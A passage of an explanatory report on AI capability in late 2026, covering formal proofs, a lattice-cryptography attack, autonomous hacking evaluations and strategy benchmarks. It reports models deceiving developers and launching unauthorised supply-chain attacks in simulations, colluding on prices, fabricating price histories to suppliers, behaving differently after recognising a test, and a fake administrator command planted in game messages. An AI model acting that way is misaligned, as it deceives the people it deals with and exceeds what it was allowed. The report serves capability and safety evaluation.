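AI has also made formal checking much more widely available. Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that in September an internal Anthropic model translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem was the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 such challenges. A team at the company Axiom did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*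 that the code runs to 43.1 million lines and that they had to work around a problem in one published argument. Models also find mistakes in proofs written in ordinary prose. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it.

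### How far mathematics is from saturation

Famous theorems are a poor measure of progress, since companies announce their successes and rarely their failures. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is more useful because its results can be compared with the number of problems the model was given. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

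The success rate is thus about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, which is about 234, or 6% of the original list. The model solved special cases of another 27% of the 372.

Some of these will turn out to be wrong. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Buzzard notes that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, but for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper, for example, claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. The manuscripts also build on one another, so a single mistake can invalidate several. One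 proof relies on two other new results from the same release to show that no algorithm can tell, for every equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

Even so, 9% is a remarkable rate. Mathematicians had so far failed to solve any of the problems on the list, and no human has ever attempted 4,000 open problems across the whole subject. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, OpenAI paid roughly $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. The 372 include 90 of the 500 problems that AI models ranked as the most important open ones in mathematics.

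The rate depends heavily on which problems are on the list, so it does not measure how much of mathematics AI can do. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that an earlier batch of ten solutions had come from about 500 attempts, or 2%. These three figures do not form a trend, since the problems differed each time.

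A problem that a model fails to solve after one prompt may still be solvable by AI. The October release included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that every one of these real parts is exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none is above 7/8, but OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure. Six weeks later, a different company's model had lowered that bound to 1/2 after months of work guided by an expert. Some of the remaining problems may also be impossible to prove or disprove, so even a perfect mathematician might score well below 100%.

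Open problems are therefore far from saturated as a test, although the Olympiad is close to it. Results on them do show that AI has reached the level of a top expert at proving theorems that someone else has stated. It is harder to tell from the Riemann proof whether AI has passed every human, because Alpöge guided much of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he moved the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

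### Choosing questions, building theories and explaining

A mathematician's job also includes finding questions worth asking, and none of the work above tests whether a model can do that. People posed all of the famous questions, OpenAI decided which 4,000 to give its model, and Alpöge decided to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians often judge a question by what its solution leads to, which can take decades to become clear.

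Tao (2026) made this point about Navier–Stokes a few days before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer would have little direct use. The problem mattered as a source of further mathematics, and a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil it for that purpose.

The evidence on whether AI can build theories is mixed. Leech and colleagues note that the 7/8 paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which suggests skilful recombination. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. After a first look at Alpöge's proof, he wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof appears to draw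 on the full power of modern work in number theory and geometry. That sounds more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics, but the proof is too long and rough for anyone to be sure yet.

A few weeks later Alpöge announced solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory. Woit (2026) quotes him in *The Singularity* as writing that "the key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition". Mathematicians usually call finding the right definition building a theory. If this definition is as good as Alpöge thinks, it would be the best evidence so far that AI can help build theories, though we can't tell from his wording how much of the searching he did himself. Woit could not find the definition in any form he could read.

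AI lags most clearly at explanation. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Aaronson expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years, according to Torres's summary of his reaction. This weakness is what one would expect from training on automatic checks, because Lean accepts an ugly proof as readily as an elegant one. Human incentives add to the problem. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observes that researchers now use Lean code as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way others can follow.

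Mathematicians disagree about how much is left for them to do. Woit thinks that pure mathematics research has already hit its "singularity", although he calls it a very narrow field. Buckmaster compared the Navier–Stokes result to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, which led De Toffoli and Duede to ask in *After Math* (2026) whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics as many people think it solved chess. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) accepts that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warns that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. Tao wants people to use AI to improve human understanding, and proposed an experiment along those lines in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about what mathematics is for, since people need human mathematicians less and less to find out which statements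 are true but still need them a great deal to understand why.

The skills that lag are the ones closest to strategy, since choosing a question or a definition means committing to a direction long before anyone can tell whether it is a good one. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, by contrast, regards the Riemann hypothesis as the result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". People chose it when they assumed that only a very general intelligence could prove it. AI's uneven record within mathematics is a reason to doubt that assumption, and so to doubt that a proof would be a good indicator.

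### From theorems to broken encryption

Most of these theorems could not hurt anyone. The main exceptions are in cryptography, because encryption is secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Much of today's encryption relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very slow. A large enough quantum computer could recover them quickly, so governments and companies are moving to methods that should resist such machines.

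Several of the new methods use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions even the best known methods are far too slow to help an attacker. Two US standards rely on problems of this kind. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to produce digital signatures.

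On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model, with proofs checked in Lean. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that three of them support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices, which have extra regularity, in quasi-polynomial time. This grows much more slowly than exponential time. To illustrate, for a problem of size n = 1,024, an exponential method with 2ⁿ steps takes a 309-digit number of steps, while a quasi-polynomial method with n^(log₂ n) steps takes 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. That is still far too many to run in practice, but the reduction is large enough that cryptographers take such a result seriously.

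The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Both judgements were made within days of the attack's publication, and they are more reassuring about the present attack than about future ones.

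A stronger discovery of this kind could change the security of the whole internet even if the AI had no strategic skill. An attack on a company's network has to get past that company's own defences and staff who may notice and respond, whereas an attack on an encryption standard works against everyone who uses it. They can respond only by replacing the standard, which takes years and doesn't protect messages that have already been intercepted and stored. The AI needs only to find the algorithm and prove that it works, and people can supply the target, the motive and the timing.

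The new attack also requires a quantum computer, so an ordinary criminal gains nothing from it. A faster method for ordinary computers would be far more dangerous. Whether the public hears about such a method depends on who finds it. Anthropic published its results, and the standards agency could respond within three days. An intelligence service that made the same discovery would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

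## Offensive hacking: from puzzles to hardened networks

Most hackers attack particular organisations rather than encryption standards, and AI has improved very quickly at this kind of hacking too. Until April 2026, no model had taken over even a small, weakly defended test network from start to finish. By November, two models could take over a much better protected one without human help, although nobody was actively defending it.

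### The parts of an attack

A typical attack has five parts. The attacker has to:

- find a flaw in the target's software or in how its owner set it up;
- turn the flaw into access, usually with an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of it;
- move through the network from the first machine to the valuable ones;
- stay unnoticed;
- choose the target and decide what to do there.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, has measured most of these skills separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the average success rates of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026 and the later GPT-6 Astra, on 22 short tasks.

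| Part of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and exploiting them | 85% | 100% |
| Attacking a network | 94% | 100% |
| Staying unnoticed | 51% | 52% |
| Choosing targets and aims | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 tasks. Both must have been about avoiding detection, since it had a perfect record on the other two types of task. The results give only a rough picture because there were so few tasks, but avoiding detection is the one skill that hardly changed between the two models.

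### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The first two kinds of short task are thus saturated, and capture-the-flag exercises are approaching saturation. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Public tests were already "totally saturated" by the end of 2025, according to David Slater of the security company Armadin, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. He adds that these tests covered only the fundamentals, and that researchers were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

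A high score can also depend on how old the flaws are. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The gap could arise because information about the older flaws was in the model's training data or because the newer flaws are harder, and the two scores alone don't show which.

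Irregular's FrontierCyber avoids planted flaws altogether. It consists of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Some require the model to discover a zero-day, meaning a flaw that the maker doesn't know about. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 34. Irregular had graded the challenges in advance by how hard it expected them to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
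|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally badly on all three lower grades. Human experts evidently can't predict very well which challenges will be difficult for a model, as one would expect if its abilities are jagged. The zeros at the bottom show that this test is far from saturated.

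Irregular also describes some of the serious flaws the model found in widely used software. One zero-day, in a database program, let an attacker run commands on the server. Another was in a web browser, but the testers had switched off one of its main protections, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past that protection. A third let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular did not publish scores for human specialists on the same challenges, so the results can't show whether AI has overtaken the best of them.

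### How fast the time horizon is growing

AISI measures time horizons in hacking with tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that human experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and that experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI uses the horizon at 80% success, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

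In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026 it lowered the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's tasks had become too short to measure the limits of the newest models. Only six took a human eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth once AISI let it use more tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without that cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The published horizons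 therefore understate what the newest models can do.

The earlier trend is better supported. AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Lyptus Research, a safety research company, made its own estimate using METR's method and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019.

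### Attacks on whole networks

A real attacker has to link dozens of steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. The first range that a model completed was The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, ends with stealing data from a protected database, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the designers grouped the steps into nine milestones, so a model that completes only part of the attack still earns a score.

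AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Its hardest is Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
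| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figure for GPT-5.5 is from The Decoder; AISI later reported it as 3 of 10. The April version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of The Last Ones across all its attempts, which means its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the total. The later version doubled the number of complete solutions, although Anthropic had only trained the same model further. On Cooling Tower, the April version got stuck on the office computers, so its failure isn't evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

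The Last Ones is an easy target because the attacker starts with access to the network, no one monitors it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, was meant to be much harder. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Most importantly, nobody planted a way in, so the models had to find a route that the designers didn't know about, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

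Both Astra models found one in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. AISI also observed that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, whereas earlier models had mostly applied known methods.

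Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against comparing the five-hour attack with the five months of construction, since building a network and breaking into it are different jobs. It also gives the fullest account of the test's limits, which matter to different degrees:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. This affects who could use the ability, but not whether the model has it.
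- A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they started much like an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about moving around once inside.
- The network had automatic security controls but no security team. Nobody tried to spot the models or throw them out.
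- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. An attacker therefore had less to search, but also fewer possible ways in.

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still fails to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky.

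Zero Energy's most important limitation for the forecast is that it has no security team. The network is very large, but like a puzzle, it can't adapt to what the attacker does.

### Networks that fight back

There is much less evidence about defended networks. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders in 20 experiments. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker arrived, and could then watch for alerts and isolate machines. On a test network modelled on a business, the attacker won all ten experiments and took over two to 12 machines each time. On one modelled on a military organisation, all ten ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

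The outcome depended entirely on the network, not on which of two defending models the researchers used or which known hacking group they told the attacker to imitate. The defenders may therefore have contributed little to the military results. In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about four hours in total to take over a business range but 48 for a military one. The new sessions lasted only about six hours. But Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of workable routes and were repeating themselves.

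The attacker in all 20 experiments was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of only 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have done better, but nobody can say by how much. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells AI security tools, including one of the defending models. The results suggest that an AI defender isn't enough to protect a badly designed network, but they don't show how a frontier model would fare against an experienced human team.

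### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest of which is "Critical." According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level in hacking if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

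OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 one level lower, at "High". That rating was challenged in July, after OpenAI models had reached real systems during tests. Fortune (2026) quoted one critic as saying that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. On 7 August the company announced that, based on its own tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model with the Critical rating when it was released. By then the model had found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. Thesis9 notes that OpenAI has since given the same rating to both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol.

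The outside evidence supports the rating only in part. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports it, because the models devised a new attack on a hardened network when given only a broad goal. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. They can both be right, since "hardened" has no agreed meaning. A network designed according to good practice, as Zero Energy was, can still be much easier to attack than the best-protected commercial products. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rating's condition on new attacks against networks than for its condition on exploiting "many" critical systems, though a model needs to meet only one of them.

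### How far behind open-weight models are

OpenAI can refuse requests, monitor how people use its models and ban users. These controls don't work on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights and run or modify it themselves. Users can often remove its training to refuse requests, and the developer can't take back copies. Defenders therefore have only the time before open-weight models catch up in which to prepare.

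AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that delay at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to work for people with over ten years' experience, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

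The delay is small compared with the pace of progress. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the leader can. If the delay stays the same, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between March and June 2027. That is a rough guess, because AISI measured the delay against models from before Mythos Preview's jump in ability, and it warns that open-weight models may not repeat that jump on schedule. Meanwhile, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers already use cheap open models against familiar weaknesses.

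### Where hacking becomes strategy

A long attack begins to resemble strategy, since the attacker has to keep track of what it has learned, recover from failures and change its plan. Earlier models were bad at all of this. AISI found that they soon stalled, so more computing time mostly wasted money. Since November 2025, the best models have made good use of computing budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. On Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, average success rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra, which solved nine of the ten at least once.

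This is real progress in planning, and it is evidence against the idea that AI can do only short, tidy tasks. But the goal is fixed, and the model still gets the quick, clear feedback that open-ended strategy lacks.

People supplied the goal in all of these tests, so the tests can't show whether a model would choose targets and aims well. Attackers may not need a model to do this. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile groups fundamentally but highly likely to make the groups faster and more efficient. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, has cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems". If the maxim is right, AI can take over most of an attacker's work while it is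 still poor at strategy. The maxim fits a burglary-style theft of data better than a long contest with an alert opponent.

Such a contest requires the attacker to judge what other people know and will believe. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports some behaviour of this kind. Astra was instructed only to complete a hacking evaluation, but in some simulations it invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate results. It carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. The experiment is good evidence that Astra will sometimes try to deceive people. Because AI models simulated the whole environment, including the developers, it is poor evidence that Astra would succeed with real people.

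Whether AI has reached top-expert level at hacking depends on what the standard includes. If an expert only has to break into a hardened network that nobody is watching, there is a strong case that the Astra models have reached that level. If the expert must also outwit a good security team, the tests so far don't show that any model can. The stricter standard counts part of strategy as hacking, so it puts the mastery of hacking later and closer to the mastery of open-ended strategy.

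## Open-ended strategy: what the tests show

No automatic check can grade a real strategy, so researchers instead test models on board and computer games, simulated businesses, and a few small real businesses. The newest models do very well at closed games and badly at running real businesses. More realistic tests are also harder to interpret.

### Civilization and Diplomacy

In the Civilization computer games, players build rival empires over hundreds of turns and can win in several ways, such as by conquest, science or culture. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) put seven language models into 307 eight-player games of Civilization V. Each turn, a model read a written report and decided which kind of victory to pursue, what to research, and how aggressive or expansionist to be. The game's own program then moved the units. It handled tactics for every player, so differences between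 players came mainly from strategy.

Knowing who won a game reveals little about how well the other seven players did. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another program to estimate each player's chance of winning at every turn, and converted the estimates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The models were only about as good as the game's built-in strategy program, which follows fixed rules and had a rating of 1500. The best model, Kimi K2.5, reached 1503, a difference well within the margin of error, and no model consistently beat the built-in program. A player that picked technologies and policies at random rated 1339, clearly below the models. By the usual Elo formula, the built-in program would finish ahead of the random player about 72% of the time.

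Most models changed the kind of victory they were pursuing two to six times per game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent at least 65% of its time pursuing a scientific victory. Frequent changes are not always good, but the models usually switched when they were already likely to lose, so they seem to have reacted to trouble more than they anticipated it.

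A separate test, also called *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 control of everything in Civilization VI through 76 tools. The models won three of 23 games against the game's built-in opponents, all on the easier of two maps.

A human player can see the map and scores on the screen, but the models received only the information they requested. Their instructions advised them to check their rivals' progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the winning rival at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the model never checked during those last 20 turns. Andrews and colleagues point out that checking might not have changed the result.

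The models also kept a diary of their plans, which the researchers compared with what they did over the next ten turns:

follow-through = (plans carried out + ½ × plans partly carried out) / all plans

A model that made ten plans, carried out four and partly carried out three would score 55%. The models' actual scores ranged from 48% to 66%. Some abandoned plans may have been sensible changes of mind, which the measure cannot distinguish from neglect. Extending the window to 20 turns raised the overall score only from 58% to 63%, which suggests that the models were not merely slow.

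Diplomacy, the game that Meta's Cicero played, tests how players deal with each other. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets any language model play it without special training. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, although 6% to 14% of orders were invalid.

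OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2 when the players could not send messages, but its lead almost disappeared when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became friendly with other players and then hesitated to take their territory.

They also tested persuasion by putting a model in charge of Turkey while every other country regarded it as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies won over other countries much more often than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command, hidden in a message, worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument. The same small model played all the other countries, so these results mostly show what works on that model. Experienced human negotiators might ignore the fake command and punish lies.

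None of these three tests included human players, and all of them used models well behind those of December 2026. The tests are better evidence of how models can fail than of how good AI is now.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Epoch AI chose the board game Earthborne Rangers because it is obscure enough that models probably did not memorise it in training. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives, but must discover them first. In the standard test, a model plays the opening part of the game ten times and takes notes. Its score is the better result from its last two games.

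The early results were poor. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published in July, reported that models scored no better after many games than at the start. They made two main mistakes:

- They took too much damage. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. Random play loses 3.5.
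- They explored too little. The strongest deck may allow twice as high a score as the weakest, and players can choose among 32 broad types. Each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games.

That summer Epoch AI paid people with a range of experience to play under similar conditions, and 13 of the 15 recruits finished. The best human score so far is a perfect 21. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models began to beat the median human on average, and occasionally to match the best, when GPT-6 Astra was released.

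Astra's first results depended heavily on one card, which let it avoid much of the travel and damage that make the game hard. The best human player had found the same trick, but earlier models had used the card without exploiting its full power. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure broader learning, and Astra's published score comes from games played without it. Finding the trick was arguably good strategy, so the ban may exclude some of the skill that a test of strategy should measure.

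Models have also begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score after ten games with its score after only two. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. This is the clearest evidence that a weakness relevant to strategy can shrink within months. But the game has fixed rules and no human opponents, and models can replay it from the start.

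### Vending machines

Money is a natural score for business simulations. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and handle complaints. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt. TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

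GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, with an average final balance of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Newer models do not always do better: Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 its predecessor, Opus 5, made.

People often compare these scores with a "human" figure of about $63,000. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, not a score a person achieved. Astra made about a quarter of that, which leaves a lot of room for improvement but does not show that a typical shopkeeper would beat it.

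Claude Fable 5.2, which leads many general rankings, finished only 12th. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it, such as how the simulation calculates demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale discounts. The suspicion may have caused the timid trading, but the two could be unrelated. If the suspicion was the cause, the score is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 would run a business it believed was real.

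In another version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email and pay each other. In a July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude with each other, but Andon Labs found that all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

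This is strategic behaviour of a sort, but the simulation makes it look better than it is. The simulation ends after a year, so a model that cheats a supplier near the end keeps the profit and avoids most of the consequences. A real supplier could sue, warn other suppliers or refuse to deliver the next year.

### Twenty years in charge of a football club

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a much longer commitment, in which a model runs an imaginary football club for 20 simulated years. The model buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, and invests in facilities and young players, and the board can fire it. Players' true abilities are hidden, and the club's scouts make consistent errors that the model has to work out.

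The simulation stops for decisions 340 to 400 times. Each time the model starts a new conversation, and the only record of its reasons and plans is a notebook that it writes for itself. The score adds up three things: trophies, growth in the club's value and the value of the squad. Each enters as a logarithm. For trophies, the formula is

points = 18 × ln(1 + H/60)

where H is the total for honours and a league title adds 100. Ten titles are thus worth about 52 points, but 20 titles are worth about 64. Near the top of the scale, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in success.

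Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score of the 15 models, 90.9. A program that could see all the hidden information scored 95.5, and a simple set of sensible rules scored 17. Wang and colleagues also had six people play, all for the first time. Four were fired repeatedly and ended with scores near zero. The other two scored 60 and 74.6. Twelve of the models averaged higher than the best human.

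This is the best result for AI in any of the management tests, and it is evidence that models can pursue an aim over a long period. But six beginners are a weak comparison. An experienced player of football management games would have been a fairer opponent, and a club director would have been a more interesting one.

The models also made different mistakes from the humans. They were very bad at learning prices. Sellers raised their asking price after each rejected bid, yet the typical model needed 30 offers for every player it signed. Fable 5 needed nine, and the program that knew the hidden prices needed one. The people had trouble with prices too, but those who survived invented lasting rules, dropped failing policies, and in one case built a separate tracking tool.

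Claude Opus 4.8 failed in a stranger way. In year 10 it wrote in its notebook that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and in year 19 it wrote much the same, but it ended with about 2.1 billion in unused reserves.

Most models did well against rivals that followed a script. When Wang and colleagues put all 15 models into one league, ten of them won the title at least once, and the champion kept it in only two of 19 seasons. Fable 5 still finished first overall, but Kimi K2.6, second in the scripted league, came ninth. The shared league ran only once, so luck may explain some of the changes in ranking, but success against scripted opponents evidently doesn't reliably predict success against opponents who respond.

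Early results were also misleading. In one scripted world, DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th. A five-year version of the test would have favoured different models, so any short test of strategy may mislead.

### An old business and a new one

Business schools use the Back Bay Battery exercise to teach managers how to deal with a new technology. The player runs a battery company for eight rounds and divides its research budget between an established product, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and an emerging one. Spending on the new product lowers profit now but may make the company stronger later.

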